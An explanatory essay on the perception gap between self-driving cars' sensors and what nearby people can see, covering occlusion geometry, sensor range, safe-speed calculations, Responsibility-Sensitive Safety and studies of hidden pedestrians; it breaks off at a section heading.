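# When an automated system sees more than the people around it: perception gaps, expected behaviour and safety

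## The problem: an action can be safe for the machine and look unsafe to a person

Automated systems often have sensors that detect things a person in the same place cannot. An action can therefore be safe given the system's information but look dangerous to anyone without it. Aviation has the longest experience of this, because cockpit warning systems have for decades alerted pilots to terrain and traffic they had not seen. Self-driving cars have since brought the same problem to public streets, where pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have no access to the sensor data.

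An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving while the system is engaged. *Driving behaviour*, a European reference page from Connected Automated Driving, also uses the term for systems that replace the driver only in part. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance and shape of objects. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives lidar's range as up to 300 metres on its fifth-generation cars in *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*. Radar does similar work with radio waves and also measures the speed of objects. In a supervised vehicle, a person watches the road and must step in when the system errs. A driverless vehicle has nobody aboard with that duty, though remote staff may be able to help when it gets stuck.

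Another example is a driverless taxi waiting at the end of a side street to turn right onto a busier road. A car parked near the corner blocks the view from the driver's seat of traffic coming from the left (this is called occlusion). According to the official explanation for the British theory test, reproduced by Driving Theory 4 All, human drivers at such junctions should stop, then edge forward slowly and keep looking, without making other road users change speed or direction. The robotaxi doesn't edge forward, because its roof lidar sits higher than a driver's eyes and has a line of sight over the parked car to the lane beyond. The lane is empty, so the robotaxi turns in one movement. To a passenger in the back seat, it seems to pull out without being able to see whether traffic is coming.

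### The perception gap

The perception gap is the difference between what the system can detect in a situation and what a given person can detect in it. Detecting something includes recognising what it is as well as registering that it is there. The gap varies from person to person. The robotaxi's passenger cannot see past the parked car, but a pedestrian waiting on the far side of the main road may see the empty lane clearly and would find nothing odd in the turn.

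The idea that safe driving depends on what the driver perceives goes back to at least 1938, when, as Scientific American recounts, the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks analysed driving with two measures. The "minimum stopping zone" is the distance a car needs to stop after the driver slams on the brakes. The "field of safe travel" is the driver's perception of the possible hazards around the car. A person drives safely when every potential hazard lies beyond the minimum stopping zone. Two drivers at the same spot with different senses therefore have different fields of safe travel, and a turn that fits inside one driver's field may run well outside the other's.

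Better perception usually comes with other advantages. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020) gives the standard argument for automated vehicles, which is that they do not get tired, drunk or distracted, make better split-second decisions, and can "see and anticipate hazards that human drivers cannot". Constant attention is valuable, but it does not create a perception gap with a careful driver, who would also have noticed the cyclist that a texting driver missed. Quick reaction does not create one either. When a ball rolls out between two parked cars, everyone can see it, and the system just brakes sooner.

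Judgement can be hard to separate from perception. In a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car was driving itself at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone towards an intersection where a Honda was turning left across its path. The Honda's driver could not see the Uber's lane and hit the car as it entered the intersection. Scientific American suggests that a person in the Uber might have noticed that turning traffic could be out of sight and slowed down, which the software was not programmed to do. The car needed software that treated the hidden area as a reason for caution, rather than better sensors.

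A rough test is to imagine giving the person the system's sensor data and time to study it. If the objection disappears, a perception gap caused it. The robotaxi's passenger, shown a lidar image of the empty lane and given reason to trust it, would probably stop worrying. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes a different kind of objection from the technology journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who complained that Waymo's cars relied on a prediction of what he would do, even though the law required them to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. More sensor data would not have resolved his complaint, because the dispute was over how a car should treat a pedestrian it has already detected.

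### Four combinations of evidence

An action is safe given certain evidence if a careful driver with only that evidence would accept the risk. It is unsafe if the evidence shows a hazard or leaves too much of the road unknown. This definition gives four cases for an immediate turn at the junction.

| | Safe on the person's evidence | Unsafe on the person's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe on the system's evidence** | No car stands near the corner, and the road is visibly empty. | A parked car blocks the passenger's view, but the roof lidar covers the empty lane behind it. |
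| **Unsafe on the system's evidence** | The road looks empty in the dark, but the lidar registers an unlit cyclist approaching. | A tall van hides the road from the passenger and from the roof lidar alike. |

With the tall van, the system has no advantage and should edge forward as a person would. Its sensors sit on the car, so a high enough obstacle blocks them too, and Waymo's comparison of the lidar's output to a bird's eye view overstates what they can detect. Waymo (2021) does acknowledge this limit, stating that its system "does not outdrive what it can see" and giving the example of a blind curve on a narrow country road. This is Gibson and Crooks's rule applied to the system's field of safe travel instead of the driver's.

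*Scenes from street* (Waymo, 2017) describes a real case similar to that of the unlit cyclist. At an intersection at night, one cyclist left the turning lane and veered back into the path of Waymo's car. Another rode into the intersection against traffic and suddenly turned towards the car, which had predicted the cyclist's path and stopped. Waymo says a human driver would have found it very difficult to see what was happening. Anyone following the car would have seen it stop for no visible reason.

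The steam that rises from utility holes in San Francisco is a milder version of the parked-car case. According to Waymo (2021), radar data help the software classify the steam as something the car can drive through. A human driver also recognises steam but has to guess what is behind a thick plume, and may well slow down where the robotaxi does not. The company chose these examples, so they show that such situations occur, but not how often.

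### Why an onlooker cannot tell

Someone watching the robotaxi turn can judge it only by the car's movement and their own view of the street. They cannot tell whether the system detected an empty lane, never checked, or produced a false clear, reporting that the way was clear when it was not.

A bystander can learn little about an automated system from a single turn. Suppose, for illustration, that the hidden lane is clear on 95 of every 100 occasions. A well-informed system turns at once on those 95 and waits on the other 5, while a reckless system turns at once on all 100. Seeing an immediate turn therefore barely helps a bystander tell the two apart. An immediate turn that ends without incident is even weaker evidence, because both systems make 95 of those. The systems behave differently only on the 5 occasions when something is coming, and a bystander will rarely be there for one of them.

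Bystanders judge a driverless car by their experience of human drivers, who are nearly always being careless if they pull out past a parked car without looking. People also routinely work out from the outside what a driver can see. California's Department of Motor Vehicles teaches in *Laws and Rules of the Road (Continued)* (2020) that if you cannot see a truck's side mirrors, the driver cannot see you. A robotaxi has no such cue. "You can't make eye contact with it, you can't know that they see you," a San Francisco road user named Shaykin said in Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), after an encounter with a malfunctioning driverless car. Fowler had the same difficulty crossing in front of Waymos more than 20 times. They stopped about three times in ten, Slashdot reports, and Fowler could not work out the pattern.

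Cautious actions are just as ambiguous. According to Issues in Science and Technology in 2020, stopping was the most common response of automated vehicles to unclear or unexpected situations. A car that stops for a cyclist whom nobody nearby has seen looks the same as one that stops because its software cannot interpret the scene.

### Whose view matters

The operator is a person with some control over the system, such as a safety driver in a test car, the owner supervising a partly automated car, or a remote assistant. Operators can intervene, and sometimes they do so when they know less than the system about what is around the car. In 2018 a Waymo safety driver in Mountain View, California, saw a car on the left move abruptly towards the Waymo's lane, took control and moved into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist had just moved from behind the Waymo into that lane to pass, and the Waymo's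 rear bumper struck the motorcycle, injuring the rider. In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive wrote that the system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle, and that in simulation it slowed down, shifted slightly within its own lane and hit neither.

Waymo had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and RAND, an American research institute, warned in the same year that a simulation of what would have happened without a takeover is only as good as the simulator's ability to predict it. Even without the simulation, it is clear enough that the safety driver, reacting quickly to a visible hazard, steered towards another that was out of view.

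Some alarming manoeuvres have no hidden justification. Tesla users in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) felt unsafe when the car accelerated or changed lanes unlike a human driver. In some of these episodes the car failed to match the speed of surrounding traffic, which sounds like ordinary bad driving. An operator has a second or two to distinguish such cases from manoeuvres the system has good reason to make. This may get harder as a system improves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that engineers correct the hazardous behaviours that safety drivers notice, so the ones that remain tend to be harder for safety drivers to detect.

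Passengers in a driverless car have less power during the ride, but they can lose trust and decline the next one. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco rider named Jeffries said that Waymos get closer to other cars than a human driver would, which sometimes prompts the thought "Ooh that was really close." Jeffries still rates them at least as highly as Uber drivers, so a startled passenger may still ride again. Other riders expect more of the machine than of people. One told Michigan Public (2024) that a robotaxi had signalled a left turn and then not made it. The rider admitted doing the same thing all the time, but had expected a robot to be perfect.

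Other road users' reactions can make a harmless manoeuvre dangerous. At the junction, a cyclist who has just come into view may brake or swerve when the robotaxi pulls out, even though it left ample room. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), four of whose seven authors work at Waymo, argues that traffic conflicts typically begin with behaviour that surprises other road users. An action can surprise people if it differs from what they expect of a driver, even when the sensor data support it. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes an experiment on merging traffic in which participants complained of abrupt speed changes and of an automated car that seemed to waver between accelerating and stopping. Some kept a larger distance or waited for the other vehicle to act first. This is a sensible response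 to a car that is hard to predict, but it also changes the traffic that the car's plan has to allow for.

Investigators and regulators judge an action afterwards, and they may be the only people who get to see what the system had registered. RAND considers reconstructing an event, including how the vehicle reached its decision, critical to any investigation. With the logs, an investigator can check whether the robotaxi's lidar covered the lane behind the parked car or the robotaxi was lucky. Coarser records don't show the difference. California requires test operators to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control from the system. A count of these doesn't distinguish a takeover that prevented a crash from one that a perception gap provoked, and RAND adds that the count varies with drivers' training and tolerance for risk.

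### When people perceive more than the system

An automated vehicle can also struggle in situations that people handle easily. RAND observes that situations that challenge a human driver might not challenge an automated vehicle, and vice versa. Many of the cases that favour people involve reading other people. Bloomfield and colleagues single out predicting intent as particularly difficult, for instance reading a pedestrian's body language or telling whether a parked car is about to move off. Such problems are common in parking lots, where a person getting into a parked car may wave to a waiting driver to signal whether the space is about to open up. Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos* explains that people understand the wave intuitively, but engineers have to teach a self-driving car what it means.

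Unusual scenes cause similar trouble. Carscoops describes a video in which a Waymo turns left at an intersection and drives into the scene of an arrest, where Los Angeles police officers are shouting with their guns drawn. The police said the incident ended quickly and did not disrupt the arrest. Almost any human driver would have understood the scene at a glance and stayed out of it. According to the California DMV, drivers must follow an officer's directions even when these conflict with signs or signals. A car that cannot interpret a shout or a raised hand therefore lacks information that the law expects a driver to act on.

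The cameras on that robotaxi presumably registered the officers, but the system seems to have missed the meaning of the scene, which makes it hard to separate perception from judgement here. The arrest belongs in the same cell of the table as the turn past the parked car because in both cases the system had apparently found no reason to stop, while a person nearby would have seen a good one. The cases differ in who was missing a fact, which was the person at the junction and the system at the arrest.

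## What sensors reveal that a driver cannot see, and which actions that makes safe

Whether the robotaxi at the junction has good reason to turn in one movement depends partly on what its roof lidar can detect beyond the parked car. The lidar looks down over the parked car, which hides a wedge of space on its far side. This wedge is tallest right behind the car and tapers to nothing farther up the lane. An approaching car is too big to fit inside it, but a small child may be hidden there.

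### Looking over an obstacle

Suppose a sensor sits at height *s*, and the far top edge of an obstacle has height *o* and lies a horizontal distance *d* from the sensor. The lowest ray that clears the edge has dropped by *s − o* over the distance *d*, and it keeps dropping at the same rate beyond. A target of height *t* therefore comes into view only if it stands at least this far beyond the edge:

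x = d(o − t)/(s − o)

The formula applies when the sensor is higher than the obstacle and the obstacle is higher than the target.

For a sensor 2.0 m above the road, a parked car 1.5 m high whose far edge is 10 m away, and a child 1.1 m tall, the formula gives 10 × 0.4/0.5 = 8 m. At that distance beyond the car, only the top of the child's head is visible, and the upper half of the body comes into view only at 19 m. A child just behind the car, who could be in the road within a second, stays hidden even though the sensor is nearly twice as high as the child.

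Moving closer shrinks the hidden area in proportion. If the far edge of the parked car is 5 m from the robotaxi's lidar, the child stays hidden for 4 m, and from 15 m onwards even the road surface is in view. The roof lidar can see the top of any vehicle at least as tall as the parked car, at any distance. It can therefore establish that no ordinary car is coming, but it cannot rule out a child on a small bicycle in the few metres behind the parked car. A human driver whose eyes are 1.2 m above the road can see over the roof only things taller than the parked car, but can often look through its windows, which the formula ignores.

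The advantage of height disappears quickly as obstacles get taller. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) considers a lidar one foot above the roof of an average sedan, or 68 inches (1.73 m) above the road. That is lower than the average light pickup, which is 76 inches (1.93 m) tall, and light pickups alone make up about 20% of the US vehicle market. A sensor at 2.0 m would be 7 cm higher than such a pickup, but with the pickup's far edge 10 m away, the child would have to stand almost 120 m behind it to be visible.

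### Seeing around corners

People use the phrase "seeing around corners" for several quite different techniques, and only some of them are in service.

The simplest method is to put sensors at the corners of the car. A driver sits well behind the front bumper and has to push the bonnet into the road before getting a view along it. A sensor on the front corner gets the same view, still by direct line of sight, when the car has barely moved. Robotaxis already use this method. Waymo (2020) put short-range lidars at four points around the sides of its fifth-generation cars, and added peripheral cameras that can "peek around a truck" to check whether overtaking is safe. The sixth-generation system, which Waymo (2026) announced in February for driverless operation, also has short-range lidars, which measure distances to pedestrians and opening car doors to within centimetres. At the junction, a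 corner sensor can cover the wedge behind the parked car that the roof lidar misses, once the robotaxi's front is level with the parked car's outer side.

A low sensor can also catch glimpses under vehicles. Suppose it sits 0.5 m above the road and 5 m from the side of a parked car with 0.2 m of ground clearance. The highest ray that passes under the near sill reaches the ground 3.3 m farther on. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the sensor covers about 1.5 m of ground on the far side, enough to detect feet if no wheel blocks the view. If the sensor looks along the car's length instead, the ray hits the ground while still under the car. A roof lidar at 2.0 m cannot see past the car in either direction, because its ray reaches only about half a metre under it. Waymo (2020) lists tight gaps, nearby objects and blind spots on hilly terrain as uses for its perimeter lidars, but not looking under parked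 cars. Such glimpses are probably best treated as an occasional bonus.

Sound travels around corners, and robotaxis make some use of this. Waymo says its roof microphones can often detect a siren, and which way it is moving, before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Microphones help only with hazards that make a loud, distinctive noise, which excludes a child behind a parked car.

Radar can in principle detect a hidden vehicle through reflections, because radio waves bounce off walls and other surfaces. The software has to recognise that the echo took an indirect path, or it will place the vehicle behind the wall. Such radar is still under development. Northeastern Global News' *These Northeastern professors are ‘sculpting’ radio waves* (2026) reports that engineers at Northeastern University are helping to develop it for the US Army, and that it might later be used to make cars safer.

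Other vehicles or roadside units could also send the car what they detect. Shetty and colleagues argue for this using the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The automated car waits to turn while a queue of vehicles in the opposite turning lane hides the lane beyond. In their example, a driver coming straight through that lane first sees the turning car 12 m before the point where their paths cross. Even with a fast reaction time of 0.7 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the driver can stop in time only at 17 mph (27 km/h) or less. Traffic at such intersections usually goes faster, so the automated car cannot guarantee a safe turn however good its software is. A message from a roadside sensor would remove the uncertainty. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that companies would have to wait for others to install equipment and that relying on outside data exposes a car to security problems.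 In 2020 the industry was aiming for cars that needed no such data. Waymo's 2026 account of its sensors covers cameras, lidar, radar and microphones, and does not mention data from other vehicles.

Non-line-of-sight imaging can detect objects outside a sensor's direct view, but it is confined to the laboratory. The lidar's laser illuminates a visible wall or floor, which scatters the light in all directions. Some of the light reaches the hidden object, bounces back to the wall or floor and then to the sensor, arriving slightly later than the direct reflection. An algorithm uses the delays to work out the object's position and rough shape. Researchers introduced the principle in 2009 and first demonstrated it in 2012, using expensive equipment.

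In *Imaging hidden objects with consumer LiDAR via motion-induced sampling*, Somasundaram, Young and colleagues (Nature, 20 May 2026) used a smartphone-grade lidar costing less than $100 to reconstruct hidden objects in three dimensions and track moving ones 30 times a second. The light returning from a hidden object is several orders of magnitude weaker than a direct reflection, so any single measurement is mostly noise. The researchers therefore combined many frames and used the movement of the sensor or the object as a source of additional viewpoints. MIT Media Lab likens this to burst photography, in which a phone combines several quick shots to get a usable picture in poor light.

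Somasundaram told Choi, in *Seeing Around Corners Using Smartphone-Grade Lidar*, that the technique could help self-driving cars detect vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians at blind intersections. Somasundaram and colleagues say it is not yet ready for deployment. It works best on reflective objects and poorly when the sensor moves abruptly, and extending its range to several metres is still an open problem. A car at 30 km/h covers more than 8 m in a second, so at its present range the method could help only a car that is already moving very slowly. Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researchers Teach Robots to See Around Corners* describes related work on a robot that uses walls as mirrors, with a more sensitive lidar that detects very faint returning light. Indoor robots moving at walking pace seem more likely than cars to use this kind of sensing first.

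### How far the sensors reach

When nothing blocks the view, range limits what can be seen. On Waymo's fifth-generation cars, the lidar reaches 300 m, and the long-range cameras can identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 m away. The radar can detect a motorcyclist from hundreds of metres away. For the sixth generation, Waymo (2024) reports that 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars provide overlapping fields of view up to 500 m around the car. Waymo was also developing trucks in 2020 and stated that their lidar could spot debris on a highway "hundreds of meters ahead", early enough to stop or change lanes.

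These are the manufacturer's figures for what the sensors can do with a clear view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the car needs more than one type of sensor because cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, while radar keeps working in rain, fog or dust that would obscure a camera's view.

Long sensor range makes some unusual actions safe, most of them cautious. A truck that changes lanes to avoid debris 300 m ahead may puzzle the driver behind, who won't see the debris for several more seconds. At 105 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the truck would need about 115 m to stop, so it has more than six seconds to find a gap and change lanes before it must brake. On city streets, parked vehicles and buildings usually block the view well short of the sensors' maximum range.

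### How sight sets a safe speed

Gibson and Crooks's rule, that a car should be able to stop before it reaches any potential hazard, can be turned into a speed limit. If the car travels at speed *v*, takes a reaction time *r* to start braking and then slows at a constant rate *a*, the rule requires

vr + v²/(2a) ≤ distance seen.

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Good tyres on a dry road allow braking at about 7 m/s². With 20 m of visible road and a reaction time of 1 second, the maximum speed is about 40 km/h. With 35 m of visible road and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it is about 72 km/h.

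| | Reaction time 1 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| **20 m seen** | 40 km/h | 53 km/h |
| **35 m seen** | 58 km/h | 72 km/h |

The increase from 40 to 58 km/h in the first column comes from the perception gap alone. In the top row, both drivers see the same stretch of road, and the machine only reacts faster. A passenger who sees 20 m of road would reasonably find 72 km/h frightening, because a person driving at that speed would cover all 20 m before touching the brake.

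A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is optimistic for an automated vehicle. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) estimate that classifying and tracking a newly detected road user takes 0.4 seconds or less, depending on the perception system. But they assume 1 second for the whole response, partly because the brakes and the speed controller take time to act. With 35 m of visible road, a vehicle that responds in 0.3 seconds can travel 14 km/h faster than one that takes 1 second and still stop within that distance.

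At 50 km/h, a car with a one-second reaction time needs about 28 m to stop. A lidar range of 300 m is more than ten times that, so extra range adds almost nothing to safety at city speeds. It is more useful to see the few dozen metres that a parked van would hide from a driver. Comparing stopping distance with sight distance also assumes that anything at the limit of sight is stationary and that nobody enters the visible stretch from the side. On a narrow lane, an oncoming car reduces the distance available for stopping. On a street lined with parked cars, a pedestrian can appear much closer than the limit of sight, so a speed that is safe for the visible road ahead can be too high to stop for someone stepping out between two parked vans.

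### What to assume about hidden road users

Every sensor leaves some areas hidden, so an automated car needs a policy for what might be there. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents one of the best-known proposals, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS is a set of mathematical rules that formalize the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one could harm others. One of its five informal principles is to be careful in areas of limited visibility.

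The model starts from minimum safe distances. Consider a car following another at speed *v*, while the car in front travels at speed *u*. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car brakes at a maximum rate *B*. The rear car accelerates at a rate *g* throughout its response time *r*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. To avoid hitting the front car, it needs a gap of

vr + ½gr² + (v + gr)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

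or no gap at all if the result is negative. If both cars travel at 72 km/h, with *g* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s² (numbers chosen for illustration), the gap is about 57 m for a response time of 1 second and 40 m for half a second. RSS therefore allows a quicker machine to follow more closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. Setting *B* too high makes traffic impossible. If the front car could brake infinitely hard, the last term would vanish, and everyone would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

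Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Once this begins, each must make a "proper response", which usually means braking within the response time. A car that doesn't is responsible for any crash that follows.

This works only if the cars can detect each other. RSS defines an object's exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line between it and the automated car. If the exposure time comes after the situation has become dangerous, the car could not have known about the danger when it began. The car cannot always avoid this problem by assuming that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a junction where a building hides the main road. However carefully a car approaches, another could always be far behind the building, coming fast enough to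 make the merge unsafe, so a car that assumed the worst would wait forever.

Their motorway example has the same structure. The car ahead might swerve at any moment and reveal a stationary vehicle right in front of it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), even with very strong braking at 10 m/s², a following car would need 45 m to stop, not counting reaction time. It covers that distance in 1.5 seconds at its initial speed. Drivers commonly leave a smaller gap than this, so a car that always kept a larger one would not fit into normal traffic.

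RSS therefore lets a car make "reasonable assumptions" about what it cannot detect. The car may assume that hidden vehicles stay within a speed range that depends on the place and on who has priority. This resolves the junction problem, since the car can creep forward to a point where it could respond safely to anything travelling below the assumed maximum. It may also assume that hidden road users have not already broken the rules, and therefore that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Otherwise, it must plan as if any hidden spot might contain a road user moving at any possible speed.

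The occlusion rule also requires a car not to create an unreasonable situation for others, who may be unable to see it. RSS describes two vehicles as hidden from each other until a single exposure time. However, a robotaxi's roof lidar can detect the top of an approaching car while a parked car still blocks that driver's view of the robotaxi. The exposure time has then passed only for the robotaxi, which has to plan for a driver who may first notice it when it is already moving.

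Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can happen if all road users follow the rules of their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), even when some areas are hidden from view. The proof depends on assumptions about behaviour that are weakest for hidden pedestrians. RSS lets a car assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle won't jump out into its path. Adults mostly don't, but small children sometimes do, and a Waymo struck a child in such a situation in Santa Monica in January 2026. Under RSS, a car can be free of responsibility for a crash that a slower car would have avoided. Graubohm and colleagues therefore object that the model primarily serves to exclude responsibility and does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

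Graubohm and colleagues also find Mobileye's guidance on pedestrians contradictory. In a 2018 document, the company rejected the assumption that someone might sprint out from behind a parked car at the limit of human ability. Cars would then have to go slower than 1 m/s even when 5 m away from the parked cars, which it called too defensive. But under the same document, a car that hits a pedestrian emerging from a hidden area is free of responsibility only if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian comes into view and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. The researchers point out that because people walk slowly, a car may have to be below 10 km/h before anyone appears. Most people drive past parked cars much faster than that.

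### The cost of caution beside parked vehicles

Graubohm and colleagues then calculated what a car must do to avoid hitting such pedestrians. They assumed that somebody is waiting to cross behind every parked vehicle large enough to hide a person. If that pedestrian could step in front of the car before it has passed, the car must be able to stop before the point where they would meet. The stopping-distance formula above gives the highest speed at which it can do so. The calculation leaves out pedestrians who run into the car's side, since this can happen even to a stationary car.

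The main simulations use values that were deliberately not worst-case. The pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s, the car takes 1 second to respond, and it brakes at 6.5 m/s². To pass a large recreational vehicle with 1 m to spare on a 50 km/h road, the car has to start slowing about 20 m before reaching it and drops below 1 m/s for a short stretch.

A pedestrian who steps out one metre from a car's path reaches it in about 0.6 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels just under 9 m, so it passes first if it is closer than that. It needs about 29 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian if it is between roughly 9 m and 29 m away when they step out. Driving more slowly narrows this range but can't eliminate it, because the pedestrian reaches the car's path before the car begins to brake.

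If the pedestrian takes time *T* to reach the car's path, the zone disappears only when the car's speed is at most 2a(T − r). A car that responds in 0.3 seconds could pass at about 15 km/h with 1 m of clearance and about 44 km/h with 2 m. A car that takes one second to respond could pass at only 12 km/h, even with 2 m of clearance. When no sensor can see past a parked van, the automated car's advantage therefore comes from reacting quickly and leaving enough room. Graubohm and colleagues likewise advise keeping as far from hidden areas as possible, which they consider the most important measure.

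In their most demanding simulation, a 2.1 m wide car drove past three recreational vehicles in a narrow street with oncoming traffic and a 30 km/h limit. The car had only 32.5 cm of clearance. The simulation compared three versions of the car: one that ignored hidden pedestrians, one that used the moderate assumptions, and one that assumed a slow response, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

| | Hidden pedestrians ignored | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
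|---|---|---|---|
| **Total travel time** | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |
| **Average speed while passing** | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 2 km/h |
| **Lowest calculated speed limit** | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |

The moderate version already brakes almost to a standstill at each parked vehicle, which Graubohm and colleagues describe as extremely uncomfortable, and it still leaves some risk. People can run at more than 10 m/s, children on bicycles or roller skates may be faster than children on foot, and winter roads can reduce braking to less than 1 m/s². Someone might also jump out of one of the parked vehicles. Drivers today accept much of this risk without thinking about it. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone how much of it automated cars may impose, and they call for a public debate about which collisions count as unavoidable.

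These results depend considerably on where the sensors are. The simulated car had a sensor at its front corner, so it could detect what was past the front of each parked vehicle and lift the restriction before it had gone by. With sensors only on the roof or behind the windscreen, the car would have had to slow down even more. A roof sensor is most useful beside ordinary cars with low, flat bonnets. If the bonnet is lower than a child, the sensor can detect the child over it, so the car can rule out a pedestrian well before it gets there. An automated car may then reasonably pass a row of hatchbacks at a speed that would be reckless beside a row of camper vans. The difference may look arbitrary to a passenger who sees only a line of parked vehicles.

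*Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2018) describes software that lets a car account for hidden road users without assuming the worst. The software uses a map to find the lanes that the sensors cannot cover and places thousands of imaginary vehicles along them, at random positions and speeds. It projects each one 1.5 seconds into the future, then picks an acceleration that balances keeping the car moving against the number of imaginary vehicles near its path. The car slows somewhat for a possible vehicle in a hidden lane but does not stop. In simulated left turns, including at intersections modelled on real ones around Ann Arbor, Michigan, this reduced the collision rate by a factor of 4.8 and gave a more comfortable ride.

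The method was compared with software that considered only the vehicles it could detect, so a large improvement is to be expected. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give safety against progress, and how likely hidden traffic is. Lacking better information, Yu and colleagues treated all positions and speeds within the limits as equally likely. A company with millions of miles of data could estimate those likelihoods better, but it would still have to choose how much risk to take.

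### Misclassification, weather and false clears

Sensors and software sometimes misreport what is in view, although everything so far assumes that they don't. A long detection range can make them seem more reliable than they are. If neighbouring lidar beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about half a metre apart at 300 m, and a child could stand between them. Even when several beams hit the target, the software must identify it. If it mistakes a standing pedestrian for a post, it will wrongly predict that the pedestrian will stay there, even though it has located them exactly.

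When a laser beam bounces off several surfaces, part of the signal can seem to come from somewhere else, and the lidar registers an object in an empty place. A false object in the lane can make a car brake unnecessarily. Котов (2026), in *В лаборатории лидар отличил реальные предметы от ложных отражений*, describes a prototype from two universities in Nanjing that separates real objects from false ones by measuring the polarisation of the returning light, meaning the direction in which the light waves vibrate. The prototype has worked in the laboratory but not yet on the road. Waymo redesigned its sixth-generation lidar to avoid distortion near highly reflective signs.

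Fog, heavy rain and spray scatter visible light, which limits both cameras and human eyes. They also impair lidar, although Waymo reports that its newest version penetrates heavy freeway spray better than before. Radar is affected least. The perception gap can therefore widen in fog, because the driver's view can worsen more than the system's. This is a poor reason for confidence, since the car then relies more on radar, the sensor least able to identify objects. New cameras may eventually help. Brown University (2026) reports a system that combines a sensor that registers only changes in brightness with a neural network that reconstructs moving objects. In laboratory tests with drifting fog and cloudy water, the reconstructions scored up to 96% for similarity to the hidden targets.

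Better sensors do not improve a vehicle's grip on the road. With 35 m of visible road and a 0.3-second reaction time, the safe speed falls from 72 km/h to about 53 km/h if a wet road halves the braking rate to 3.5 m/s². On a winter road that allows only 1 m/s², it falls to 29 km/h.

A false clear is more dangerous than a ghost, because the car goes ahead where it should have waited. It can arise when a lidar gets no return from a spot, since the spot may be empty or the sensor may not have covered it. Uecker and Zöllner (2024) ran into this problem in *Can You See Me Now?*, when they tried to map the blind spots of different sensor arrangements. Engineers often draw a sensor's coverage as a cone or slice of a circle, which leaves out details of real scenes such as obstacles and limited resolution. Uecker and Zöllner instead simulated traffic scenes and added a reference lidar that appeared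 at a different random position around the car at each step. Wherever the reference lidar hit a surface, they measured the distance to the nearest point that the car's own sensors had detected, and treated a large distance as a blind spot.

In one test, Uecker and Zöllner fitted a car with one front camera and two rear-facing cameras on the side mirrors. The car's body created substantial blind spots at ground level in front of the bonnet and behind the car, which were smaller higher up. A small child or a dog is therefore easier to miss than an adult in the same place. The method helps designers choose where to put sensors, but a car on the road has no reference lidar for checking what its sensors have missed. Its software must keep track of which areas the sensors have covered and treat the rest as unknown, even if they seem empty.

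Combining sensors reduces the risk of missing an object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend that at least two independent systems be able to detect any given object. If each missed one pedestrian in a thousand, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. But misses often share a cause. A tall van can block both the camera and the lidar, and dense fog degrades both. Waymo adds a separate onboard system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision. This check can catch a bad plan based on good information, but it can catch a path wrongly judged clear only if it has some evidence that the planning software lacked or ignored.

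The robotaxi at the junction should therefore turn immediately only when its software can confirm that the sensors covered the lane, including the strip right behind the parked car, and found it empty. If a passing truck briefly blocks the lidar, or spray reduces the returns, the car should edge forward as a human driver would, since a few seconds' delay is far less harmful than wrongly judging the lane to be clear.

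## What people expect of a driver, and how a correct action can cause a crash

Even if the robotaxi's sensors have covered the whole lane and found it empty, the turn can still cause a crash, because other people at the junction act on what they expect a car waiting beside a parked car to do next. A cyclist who expects it to creep forward may already be moving out to pass in front of it. Philosophers who study social norms divide such expectations into what people think a driver will do and what they think a driver should do.

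### Three kinds of expectation

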